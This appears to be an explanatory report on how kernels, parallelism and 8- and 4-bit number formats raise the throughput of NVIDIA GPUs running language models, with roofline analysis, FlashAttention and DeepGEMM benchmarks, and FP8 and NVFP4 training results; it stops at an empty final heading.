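# Software, kernel and numerical-precision gains in throughput on existing AI hardware

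## What limits the throughput of an AI chip, and how it is measured

The throughput of an AI chip is the amount of work it completes per second, counted in arithmetic operations or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Many large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. A GPU's hardware stays the same, but its throughput on a real model changes as engineers change the software. They rewrite kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication. They also store and multiply numbers in fewer bits, build models that need less arithmetic per token, and divide work among chips so that fewer sit idle.

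A fixed stock of AI chips can do more training and generate more text if its software improves. Anyone who estimates the world's AI capacity by counting chips therefore also needs to estimate how much software has already raised their throughput and how much further it could. This requires measuring the most a chip could do and identifying where it loses time.

### Where the time goes

A GPU does most of its arithmetic in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. A neural network is largely a series of matrix multiplications, which consist of floating-point multiplications and additions, or FLOPs. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, can perform about 989 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers. However, the numbers must first reach the matrix units, and most are initially stored far from them.

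*Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, by Guo, Zadouri and Dao, gives access times and data rates for the H100's memory. A thread (the smallest strand of a running program) reaches its own registers in a few nanoseconds, and all the registers together deliver more than 100 terabytes per second (TB/s). The shared memory beside each group of matrix units takes 10 to 20 nanoseconds and delivers 20 to 30 TB/s across the chip. A larger cache takes 150 to 200 nanoseconds and delivers 5 to 10 TB/s. Main memory takes about 400 nanoseconds and delivers 3.35 TB/s, a rate known as the memory bandwidth. Only main memory, which holds 80 GB, has room for a large model, while each block of shared memory holds at most 256 KB. The chip therefore has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from main memory repeatedly.

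When a model is too large for one chip, data must also move between chips. NVLink, the connection between neighbouring GPUs, carries 900 GB/s on the H100, about a quarter of the main memory's rate. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek about a model they trained on 2,048 GPUs, lists memory capacity, computational efficiency and the bandwidth between chips as the constraints that growing models have exposed.

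The matrix units also depend on slower parts of the chip. Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, includes a step called softmax, which needs exponentials computed by separate special function units. According to *FlashAttention-4*, which describes an attention kernel for NVIDIA's newer B200, 16-bit matrix throughput rose from 1 to 2.25 petaFLOP/s (quadrillions of FLOPs per second) between the H100 and the B200, while the number of special function units and the bandwidth of shared memory did not change. Software written for the older chip can therefore leave a larger share of the matrix units idle on the newer one, and rewriting the kernel recovers some of that capacity.

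### The roofline

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook that Jacob Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind, reduces all this to two times:

time for arithmetic = FLOPs ÷ the chip's FLOP/s

time for data = bytes moved ÷ bandwidth

If the chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, an operation takes at least as long as the slower of the two steps. If it cannot overlap them at all, the operation takes the sum of both times, which is at most twice the time of the slower step. An operation is compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer, which keeps the matrix units fully busy. It is memory-bound when fetching the data takes longer, and a faster matrix unit would not speed it up.

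Whether an operation is compute-bound or memory-bound depends on its arithmetic intensity, the ratio of FLOPs to bytes moved. The threshold is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. For 16-bit operations on the H100, that is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 FLOPs per byte, and any operation with a lower intensity is memory-bound. A dot product of two long vectors does half a FLOP for every byte it loads, so it cannot run faster than 1.7 trillion FLOP/s on that chip, under 0.2% of the peak. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat where arithmetic takes over, a shape that gives the roofline its name.

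Matrix multiplication can be compute-bound. Multiplying a batch of B tokens, each a row of D numbers, by a D × F matrix of weights in a 16-bit format takes 2BDF FLOPs and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. If B is much smaller than D and F, as it usually is, the weights make up nearly all the bytes, so the intensity is about B, the number of tokens that share one reading of the weights. The H100 therefore becomes compute-bound at roughly 300 tokens. The threshold is about the same at 8 bits, because the chip does arithmetic twice as fast and each weight takes half as many bytes.

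The same reasoning applies one level down, between shared memory and the matrix units. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, timed single matrix instructions on the B200. For a small 16-bit shape, loading the operands takes 48 clock cycles and the arithmetic takes 32, so the matrix unit is idle for a third of the time. Doubling one side of the operation balances the two. If a kernel uses the wrong shape, more main-memory bandwidth cannot recover the lost throughput.

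A roofline is an optimistic bound. *DeepSeek-V3*, a series of worked performance analyses of the model of that name, starts from the roofline as the "speed of light" and then corrects for real conditions to predict what a profiler would record.

### Peak throughput depends on the number format

The flat part of the roofline is the chip's peak throughput, the most arithmetic its maker says it can do per second. This peak differs by number format. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. If a chip has units for the shorter format, halving the bits roughly doubles the peak.

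| GPU | Architecture and year | BF16 peak (petaFLOP/s) | FP8 peak (petaFLOP/s) | FP4 peak (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | Ampere, 2020 | 0.31 | no units | no units | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100, H800 | Hopper, 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | no units | 3.35 TB/s |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 TB/s |
| GB300 (one GPU of 72) | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 TB/s |

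The figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100, its specifications for the H100, its data sheet for the eight-GPU DGX B200 server (NVIDIA, 2026), and its page for the GB300 rack. Per-GPU figures for the server and rack are their totals divided by the number of GPUs. NVIDIA introduced FP8 units with Hopper and FP4 units with Blackwell. The A100 has no FP8 units, but it can multiply 8-bit integers at 624 trillion operations a second. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same amount of memory, but its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900, which matters a great deal when a model spans many chips.

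From the A100 to the GB300, peak throughput in the shortest floating-point format rose 48-fold, while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold. Shorter numbers offset only part of this gap, by letting each byte carry two FP4 values instead of half a BF16 value.

Every number in the table is a dense peak, which assumes that the chip performs all the multiplications. NVIDIA's headline figures are often twice as high because they assume that half the weights are zero, in a fixed pattern that lets the hardware skip them. For example, the H100's specifications list a sparse peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16, marked with an asterisk. NVIDIA's page for its eight-GPU HGX boards labels 72 petaFLOP/s of FP8 on the B200 as dense, but the DGX B200 data sheet gives 72 as the sparse figure and 36 as the dense one. NVIDIA's comparison of its chip generations lists Blackwell at 10 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 5 in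 FP8, about 10% above the B200 in the DGX server. That difference matters little for most purposes, but mistaking a sparse peak for a dense one halves a chip's apparent utilization.

### One large model on one chip

Language models generate text in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the weights.

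In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. If such a model has 70 billion parameters stored in FP8, its weights fill 70 GB and just fit on an H100. Each decoding step reads all the weights, which takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. This limits the chip to about 48 steps per second and a single user to 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token is two FLOPs per parameter, or 140 billion FLOPs, which would take 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's FP8 peak. The chip therefore runs at about 0.3% of that peak, and even a perfect matrix kernel would not give the user more tokens per second.

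Batching changes the picture, because the chip reads the weights once per step and can then apply them to one token from each of many users. If the weights were all it had to read, 295 users could share a step. Each would still receive 48 tokens per second, the chip would produce some 14,000 in total, and reading and arithmetic would take equally long. In practice the chip also has to read each user's KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that attention consults for every new one. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes published online, includes the cache in its lower bound for a decoding step, which must last at least as long as the slower of these two:

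reading = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic = users × FLOPs per token ÷ peak

Suppose each user's cache takes 0.3 GB. An H100 that holds the 70 GB model has 10 GB left, enough for about 32 users. Each step then reads almost 80 GB, so the chip makes 42 steps per second and produces about 1,350 tokens per second in total. That is 28 times the output for one user, though each user receives tokens at a 12% lower rate and the total is still under 10% of peak.

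Spreading the model over several chips makes room for more caches, but it doesn't lift the limit, because it multiplies arithmetic and bandwidth by the same factor. On one chip's figures, each additional user with a 0.3 GB cache adds 0.09 milliseconds of reading and only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the system never becomes compute-bound and cannot pass about 79% of peak, however many users share it. With caches of 3 GB, as in a conversation ten times as long, the ceiling falls to about 8%. How To Scale Your Model shows in an exercise on the general case that when every item in a batch has its own 8-bit matrix, the intensity stays at about 2 FLOPs per byte whatever the batch size.

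Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, need larger batches to reach balance, because the chip reads the weights of many experts but uses only a few of them to process each token. *token economics* (2026), another set of online notes, puts the balance point near 300 sequences for dense models on essentially every data-centre GPU from the A100 onwards, and at about 2,400 for a model that uses one expert in eight. The figures in the table imply more variation between chips, with the A100 balancing at about 150 tokens and the GB300 in FP4 at about 470.

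Prefill, by contrast, is compute-bound on the same hardware, because even a single user's 1,000-token prompt is a batch of 1,000 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 71 milliseconds of arithmetic for that prompt and the same 21 milliseconds to read the weights. Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that prefill sets the time to the first token and decode sets the rate at which the rest appear. That rate, in tokens per second for one user, is the interactivity of the service.

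An operator can nearly always raise total throughput by enlarging the batch, but this lowers interactivity, the rate at which each user receives tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore reports inference results as curves of throughput against interactivity. A single ratio between two systems is not very informative unless both are compared at the same interactivity. NVIDIA, citing SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026, says that the B200 generates tokens from the open model GPT-OSS-120B about 4.5 times more cheaply than the H100. The H100 figure is for 66 tokens per second per user with the inference program vLLM, and the B200 figure is for 55 with TensorRT-LLM. The ratio therefore reflects different software and a slower service as well as a new chip.

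### Utilization

The usual measure of how well software uses a chip is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It is the arithmetic that the model requires, divided by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time:

MFU = tokens × FLOPs required per token ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

Software that is short of memory during training often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. The repeated arithmetic does not count as "required" FLOPs. Guo and colleagues show a similar difference between total and useful work in memory traffic. Their softmax kernel on an H100 moved 3.01 TB/s, about 90% of the memory's limit. A kernel that the PyTorch compiler generated for the same job also saturated the memory, but it loaded its input twice, so its useful rate was only about 2 TB/s.

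To interpret an MFU figure, readers also need to know which number format the peak is for. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If a cluster trains the 70-billion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens per second per H100, its MFU is 42% against the BF16 peak and 21% against the FP8 peak.

A utilization of 100% is not a realistic target. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s and B200s can usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, while Google's TPU chips get closer to 95%. Chen and Patel's measurements on the B200 suggest one cause. Matrix instructions in large shapes came near the stated peak when hundreds were in flight at once, but real kernels keep only one to four in flight, and with four the throughput topped out at 78 to 80%. *FlashAttention-4* reports 71% of the BF16 peak for its kernel, which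 leaves little room for improvement if the practical ceiling is about 80%. A whole training run also loses time to communication between chips and other delays.

### Three kinds of gain

Rearranging the definition of MFU shows where a software gain can come from:

tokens per second per chip = MFU × peak ÷ FLOPs required per token

Software can raise the MFU through better kernels, larger batches and better parallelism, but only up to a hard limit somewhere below 100%.

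Software can raise the usable peak by moving to a shorter number format. On an H100, going from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak, and on a B200 FP4 doubles it again. Each step is available only once, and only on chips with the right units. *Throughputmaxxing*, an account by the inference company Doubleword of tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives an example of this limit. Most of the model's weights come in FP4, which Blackwell's units multiply directly but Hopper chips have to handle in software. Shorter weights still help a memory-bound chip that lacks FP4 units. In FP4 the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, and an H100 could read it about 96 times per second, instead of 48 in FP8, even if it converted every weight to FP8 before multiplying.

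Throughput can also rise because the model needs less work per token. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for each token. Such gains can leave MFU unchanged or lower it while throughput rises, so MFU alone does not capture them. Speculative decoding is harder to classify. A method that takes little compute guesses several tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass. This adds arithmetic but reads the weights fewer times, so it mostly appears in the formula as a higher MFU.

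The three gains multiply, and published comparisons often combine them with each other and with gains from new hardware. NVIDIA advertises a 50-fold rise in "AI factory output" for the GB300 over Hopper, the product of a tenfold gain in speed per user and a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt. Because the projection compares GB300s in FP4, with software that runs prefill and decode on separate chips, against H100s in FP8 with simpler batching, it doesn't isolate the software gain on a fixed chip.

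A throughput gain counts only if model quality stays the same. A shorter format rounds numbers more coarsely, which can make the model's predictions worse, and a model that does less work per token may be a weaker model. Low-precision training therefore has to be judged by the loss gap, which is how much higher the model's prediction error is than if it had been trained in BF16. If an FP4 run processes tokens twice as fast but needs 10% more of them to reach the same error, the real gain is a factor of about 1.8.

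## Benchmarks of single kernels: attention and matrix multiplication

Attention and matrix multiplication make up most of a language model's arithmetic, and engineers have tuned their kernels more heavily than almost any others. A kernel benchmark times one such operation on one chip, at a chosen size and in a chosen number format. If the time falls on the same chip, the software has improved. The benchmark leaves out the rest of the model, so the gain for a whole training step is smaller and has to be calculated separately.

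### Attention without the full matrix

Attention starts from three matrices, the queries Q, keys K and values V. Each has one row of d numbers for every one of the N tokens in a sequence. The calculation has three steps:

S = QKᵀ ÷ √d

P = softmax of each row of S

O = PV

Each row of S contains scores for how relevant every token is to one token. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output for a token is the average of all the values, using those weights. A model runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. In causal attention, which language models use to generate text, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the scores are not used.

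S and P each have N × N entries. For N = 32,768 tokens and d = 128, P takes up 2.1 GB per head in BF16, while Q, K and V take up about 8 MB each. Older implementations wrote S to main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote P, and read that back for the second multiplication. These reads and writes took up much of the running time.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, kept the full matrices S and P out of main memory by doing all three steps in one kernel, one tile at a time. The kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into fast on-chip memory. It computes that tile of S, turns it into weights, multiplies the weights by the values and adds the result to a running output. Then it discards the tile and moves on to the next block of keys and values.

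The softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on the sum over a whole row. But the output for one token is just one sum divided by another:

output = (sum of eˢ × v over all tokens) ÷ (sum of eˢ over all tokens)

The kernel can build up both sums block by block and divide at the end. Exponentials of large scores would overflow, so it also has to subtract the row's largest score, m, from every score, but m isn't known until the kernel has processed the whole row. The kernel therefore uses the largest score so far as m. When a new block contains a larger score, the kernel multiplies both running sums by e^(old m − new m).

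Suppose the first tile holds the scores 1 and 3, and the second holds 5. After the first tile, the running maximum m is 3 and the sum in the denominator is e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135. The second tile raises m to 5, so the kernel multiplies 1.135 by e⁻² and adds e⁰, which gives 1.154. Computing the softmax over all three scores at once gives the same sum, e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + e⁰.

FlashAttention computes attention exactly, apart from rounding. Many earlier methods approximated attention with fewer FLOPs but often ran no faster, because their designs did not account for the time spent moving data. FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the standard method because, in training, it recomputes the attention scores (S) and their softmax (P) during the backward pass instead of storing them. Dao and colleagues timed both methods on an A100 with GPT-2 medium and 1,024 tokens. The arithmetic rose from 66.6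 to 75.2 billion FLOPs, but main-memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

They also proved that no exact method can need asymptotically less main-memory traffic across all sizes of on-chip memory. FLOPs still grow with the square of the sequence length, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), so later versions have focused on keeping the arithmetic units busy.

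### Why each GPU generation needed a new version

The A100 divides its work among 108 processors. A batch of long sequences contains few attention heads, so some processors are idle if the kernel assigns each head to a single processor. FlashAttention-2 (2023) also split the work along the length of the sequence, which kept more processors in use.

Hopper chips such as the H100 introduced matrix and copy instructions that run in the background while other threads continue. To exploit this, FlashAttention-3 (2024) assigned some threads to issue loads and multiplications and others to compute the softmax. The matrix units could then work on one tile during the softmax of the previous one, as Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) explain in *MpFA*, a paper on a later attention kernel. FlashAttention-3 also added support for FP8.

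FlashAttention-3 could not run on Blackwell chips because, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, Blackwell dropped the matrix instructions it relied on. The replacement instructions write results to tensor memory, a new 256 KB store in each processor that the programmer has to manage.

FlashAttention-2 runs on the B200, but slowly. NVIDIA reports that at 32,768 tokens FlashAttention-4 is 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 3.15 times as fast in the backward pass. If FlashAttention-4 was running near its best speed of about 1,600 teraFLOP/s, FlashAttention-2 reached roughly 450 teraFLOP/s, which is about a fifth of the B200's BF16 peak and less than half of the H100's.

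Compilers have not closed this gap. PyTorch's FlexAttention tool generates kernels for unusual forms of attention. It originally used Triton, a language and compiler for GPU code. On Hopper, its kernels at first reached roughly 80% of FlashAttention-3's throughput, and later only about 60%, because the hand-written kernel improved faster. When PyTorch let the tool build on FlashAttention-4 instead, throughput rose by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2 on compute-bound workloads. On an H200, which uses the older Hopper architecture, the factor was 1.3 to 2.0 for three common attention patterns.

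### How FlashAttention-4 keeps the matrix units busy

The B200 has 148 processors. In each clock cycle, one processor can do 8,192 FLOPs of BF16 matrix arithmetic, evaluate 16 exponentials and read 128 bytes from shared memory. The matrix arithmetic rate is twice the H100's, but the other two have not risen.

*FlashAttention-4* gives cycle counts on the B200 for a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys, with d = 128. The two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³ FLOPs, which take 1,024 cycles. The 128² exponentials also take 1,024 cycles, and reading the operands from shared memory takes 768. At the H100's rate, the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials. If a kernel on the B200 finished the multiplications before starting the exponentials, the matrix units would be idle at least half the time.

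FlashAttention-4 handles two tiles of queries at once in each processor and alternates between them. While the matrix units work on one tile, other threads compute the softmax for the other. Because the multiplications write their results to tensor memory, the kernel has more registers free for the softmax than it would on Hopper.

The kernel also moves 10 to 25% of the exponentials to the ordinary multiply-add units, which would otherwise be mostly idle. It splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which only requires changing the number's exponent bits, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a cubic polynomial. The polynomial's largest relative error is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. Rounding to BF16 introduces an error about 44 times as large, so the approximation barely reduces accuracy.

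FlashAttention-4 also saves work in the running softmax. The original method rescales its totals whenever it finds a larger score, but FlashAttention-4 keeps the old reference score unless the correction would exceed a factor of 256. The output stays correct because the final division cancels the reference score.

Shared memory is the bottleneck in the backward pass. The five multiplications per tile take 2,560 cycles, while moving the data takes 3,328. FlashAttention-4 uses a Blackwell feature that lets two neighbouring processors carry out one larger multiplication, each loading half of one operand. This cuts the time for moving data to 2,688 cycles, about 5% more than the multiplications take.

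In causal attention, later tokens attend to more tokens, so their tiles take longer to process. If the processors start with the short tiles, some finish early and wait while others work through the longest ones. FlashAttention-4 starts with the longest tiles, within groups small enough for the cache. In the developers' tests on an H200, this raised throughput by 4 to 8% for ordinary multi-head attention.

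### Measured throughput on the B200

The developers tested the kernel on BF16 inputs with sequences from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and adjusted the batch size so that each test contained about 32,000 tokens. They averaged ten runs after five warm-up runs. The best result was 1,613 teraFLOP/s, but the abstract of the *FlashAttention-4* conference paper gives 1,605. Both figures are about 71% of the BF16 peak.

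In the forward pass, FlashAttention-4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel. (The conference abstract gives 2.4 as the maximum over Triton.) Its developers helped NVIDIA build some of the techniques into cuDNN, and newer versions of the library are about as fast as FlashAttention-4. On a B200, updating the library could therefore make attention up to 1.3 times as fast for someone already using cuDNN, while only someone switching from the Triton kernel could gain up to 2.7 times.

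The 71% is also a best case. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, measured FlashAttention-4 again on a B200 at 1,000 watts. Shah had worked on the original kernel. Their peak of 1,582.5 teraFLOP/s, at 32,768 tokens, was within 2% of the published one. Shorter and causal workloads ran much more slowly:

| Sequence length | Non-causal, forward | Causal, forward | Non-causal, backward | Causal, backward |
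|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,374 (61%) | 720 (32%) | 823 (37%) | 485 (22%) |
| 2,048 | 1,467 (65%) | 1,020 (45%) | 1,061 (47%) | 751 (33%) |
| 4,096 | 1,521 (68%) | 1,244 (55%) | 1,228 (55%) | 985 (44%) |

The figures are in teraFLOP/s, with the share of the B200's 2,250 teraFLOP/s BF16 peak in brackets. Throughput is lower on short sequences because the kernel spreads its start-up and wind-down overhead over fewer tiles. The causal columns are the relevant ones for language models, which train with causal attention. The backward percentages overstate MFU, because one of the five multiplications only recomputes S and would not count towards it.

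Stashuk and colleagues then wrote a faster kernel. It sets in advance the number it subtracts from the scores, so it never has to rescale its totals, and it computes all the exponentials with a fast approximation. For non-causal attention, it reached 1,786.8 teraFLOP/s at 32,768 tokens, about 79% of peak. Across 24 test cases, it was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. For causal attention, the gain was only 3.1%, and the forward pass was 1.5% slower. The kernel was also less precise, with a relative error in the query gradient of 1.5% in the worst non-causal case, against 0.24% for FlashAttention-4.

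Little idle time remains in the non-causal forward kernel. In one profile, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the idle cycles would raise throughput by only 3.7%. A kernel this busy should reach more than 79% of peak throughput, which suggests that the chip was running below the clock speed NVIDIA uses to calculate the peak. However, the profile and the throughput test used different power limits, so they are not directly comparable.

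On the B200, each improvement in the forward pass has been smaller than the last. FlashAttention-4 was 3.6 times as fast as a kernel designed for older chips and at most 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library, and its successor added about 13% for non-causal attention. Part of this work replaces the chip's exponential units with software, which will help less on the B300 and GB300 because they evaluate exponentials twice as fast as the B200.

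### How close matrix multiplication comes to peak

Outside attention, most of the arithmetic is multiplying a batch of tokens by a fixed matrix of weights. *DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides DeepSeek's kernels for this operation and reports their speeds on the H800 in FP8. The best result was 1,358 teraFLOP/s, or 69% of the chip's FP8 peak, for 4,096 tokens and a 16,384 × 7,168 weight matrix. The worst was 206 teraFLOP/s, about 10% of peak, for 64 tokens and a smaller matrix.

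The roofline explains much of the difference. With 64 tokens and the large matrix, the kernel does about 126 FLOPs for each byte it moves, so the H800's memory bandwidth limits it to about 420 teraFLOP/s. It reached 336 teraFLOP/s, which is 17% of the arithmetic peak but 80% of the memory limit. With 4,096 tokens, the same matrix needs only a tenth of the memory bandwidth, and the losses have other causes. For example, Hopper's matrix units accumulate FP8 results imprecisely, so the kernel also has to add up partial results on the chip's ordinary cores.

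Zhao and colleagues compared these kernels with their earlier, already optimized implementation, which they had built on an NVIDIA template library. The gain was at most 1.2-fold for 4,096 tokens and 1.4- to 2.7-fold for 64 tokens, where the old code used the chip poorly.

Some of the improvements came from small changes. Dividing a 256 × 7,168 output into blocks of 128 × 128 makes 112 blocks, which leaves 20 of the H800's 132 processors idle. Using blocks of 128 × 112 makes 128 blocks and leaves only four processors idle. The DeepSeek engineers noticed that a newer NVIDIA compiler produced faster code and traced the difference to a single bit in a series of instructions. They wrote a script to set such bits, which gained more than 10% in some cases.

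These kernels run only on Hopper, though LMSYS (2025) added a Blackwell version of DeepGEMM to the inference program SGLang. Chen and Patel's instruction timings suggest a practical limit of 78 to 80% of peak on the B200.

### From one kernel to a whole model

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

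Here p is the share of the original time that the part takes, and s is the speed-up of that part. Suppose attention takes 30% of a training step and a new kernel is 2.7 times as fast. The step then takes 70% + 11% = 81% of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.23. Even an infinitely fast attention kernel could not speed up the step more than 1.43-fold. FlashAttention-4's 1.3-fold gain over cuDNN would speed up the same step by 7%, and the 7.3% gain from Stashuk and colleagues' kernel would speed it up by 2%.

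The share p depends heavily on sequence length. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, so its weights require about 16 billion FLOPs per token in a forward pass. It has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so causal attention adds about 262,000 FLOPs per token for every token in the sequence. By this count, attention makes up 12% of the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens, 30% at about 26,000 and 68% at 131,072. An attention kernel 2.7 times as fast would speed up the whole pass by a factor of 1.08 at 8,192 tokens and 1.75 at 131,072.

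A kernel's share of run time can differ from its share of arithmetic, because kernels run at different fractions of peak speed. Deng and colleagues measured run time for this model on a data-centre Blackwell GPU. At 128,000 tokens, attention took 72.5% of GPU time in prefill, close to the estimate from FLOPs. It took 91.4% in decode, because it must read the long KV cache for every new token.

Faster matrix multiplication speeds up an attention kernel by less than it speeds up the multiplications themselves. In Deng and colleagues' tests at 64,000 tokens, the two matrix multiplications took 1,024 of the 1,707 cycles that BF16 attention spent on each tile. Deng and colleagues switched the first multiplication to NVFP4, an FP4 format in which every 16 numbers share a scale factor, and the second to FP8. The multiplications fell to 384 cycles, matching the theoretical speedup of 2.67 times,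 but the whole kernel became only 1.38 times as fast because the softmax and the data movement did not speed up with them.

Using NVFP4 for both multiplications should in theory have made the kernel four times as fast, but it ran at 0.87 times the speed of the BF16 version. The softmax produces P inside the kernel, so the kernel also has to convert P to FP4. This requires finding the largest value in every group of 16, computing the scale factors and moving P from tensor memory to shared memory. Training is harder still, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes FP8 and FP4 attention kernels for Blackwell, because each matrix takes part in two multiplications that group its numbers along different axes. The kernel therefore generally needs two low-precision copies of each matrix.

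Few kernel papers measure the effect on a complete model. *FlashAttention-4* contains only kernel benchmarks. PyTorch trained Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s with its new attention code, but only to check that the model reached the same loss, and did not report the run's speed. Single-chip benchmarks also leave out communication between chips.

The original FlashAttention has the clearest end-to-end results. Dao and colleagues made attention up to 7.6 times as fast in GPT-2 and trained the model about three times as fast as two standard implementations. By Amdahl's law, a threefold speedup would have required attention to take about 77% of the baseline's time, which is plausible only because the old method was so slow. They also beat the MLPerf industry benchmark's training record for BERT-large, an earlier language model, by 15% on sequences of 512 tokens. This gain was smaller because the baseline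 was already highly tuned and attention takes a smaller share of the time at such short lengths.

In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026), an FP4 kernel for non-causal inference reached up to 2.13 times the throughput of BF16 attention. A different low-precision kernel, for causal training, made a complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU at most 1.14 times as fast. Only the second figure measures training throughput, and because the two come from different kernels, they don't show how much of a given kernel's speedup carries over to a full training step.

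Deng and colleagues report a much larger end-to-end gain for inference: 2.81 times the output of BF16 FlashAttention-4, averaged over two models. Faster attention alone cannot explain this gain. Their kernel was about 1.3 times as fast in prefill and 2.08 times as fast in decode, so with the time shares above, Amdahl's law would give end-to-end gains of 1.2 times for prefill and 1.9 times for decode. Two other features of the kernel probably contributed. It shrinks the KV cache by a factor of 2.56, and it works with a CUDA feature that records a sequence of kernel launches in advance, which FlashAttention-4's decode path does not support. Compared with the FP8 kernels in FlashInfer, an open inference library, end-to-end output was only 1.06 times as high at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

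## Experiments with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers in training and inference

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak throughput and reduce its memory traffic, but their coarser rounding can make a model worse. Experiments therefore need to measure both speed and how the loss compares with BF16.

### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

Matrix units receive their inputs over fixed-width connections, which can carry two FP8 numbers in the space of one BF16 number. A circuit that multiplies short numbers is also much smaller than one that multiplies long ones. Designers can therefore build units that do twice as many multiplications per clock cycle in FP8 as in BF16.

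Using fewer bits does not always make arithmetic faster. On Blackwell, the 6-bit format MXFP6 runs at twice the BF16 rate, the same as FP8, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report by NVIDIA. Going from 8 to 6 bits therefore reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic time.

### Training in 8 bits

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range and mantissa bits that set its precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two ways to divide 8 bits. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits and can represent values up to 448. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, so it has a wider range but less precision. Hopper chips have units for both formats.

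Many numbers in a neural network fall outside these ranges, so the software divides each block of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 this way on H800s, with one scale factor for every 128 × 128 block of weights and one for every 128 activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers.

The speed gain in practice is well below the twofold gain in peak throughput. In NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on B200s.

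### How NVFP4 stores numbers

An FP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. It can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4 therefore relies heavily on scale factors. Every 16 consecutive numbers share an FP8 scale, so a block takes up 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. This is 3.6 times less than BF16, whereas 4-bit numbers without scales would take up four times less.

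The software chooses each scale so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. If the largest is 0.9, the scale is 0.15, and another number in the block, 0.4, becomes 2.67, which rounds to 3 and stands for 0.45. If one of the block's 16 numbers were an outlier of 12, the scale would be 2. The 0.4 would then become 0.2, and all 15 numbers other than the outlier would round to zero.

The FP8 scales have a limited range, so NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. To set this scale, the software has to find the matrix's largest value, which can require an extra pass through main memory.

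Blackwell also supports MXFP4, a 4-bit format with blocks of 32 numbers and scales that must be powers of two. If the largest number in a block is 3.1, the ideal scale is about 0.52, but MXFP4 rounds it up to 1 to keep that number in range. 3.1 then becomes 3, and the block never uses the values 4 and 6. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format. Its loss was higher than with BF16 by about 2.5% in MXFP4 and 1.5% in NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the NVFP4 loss.

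### A training step in 4 bits

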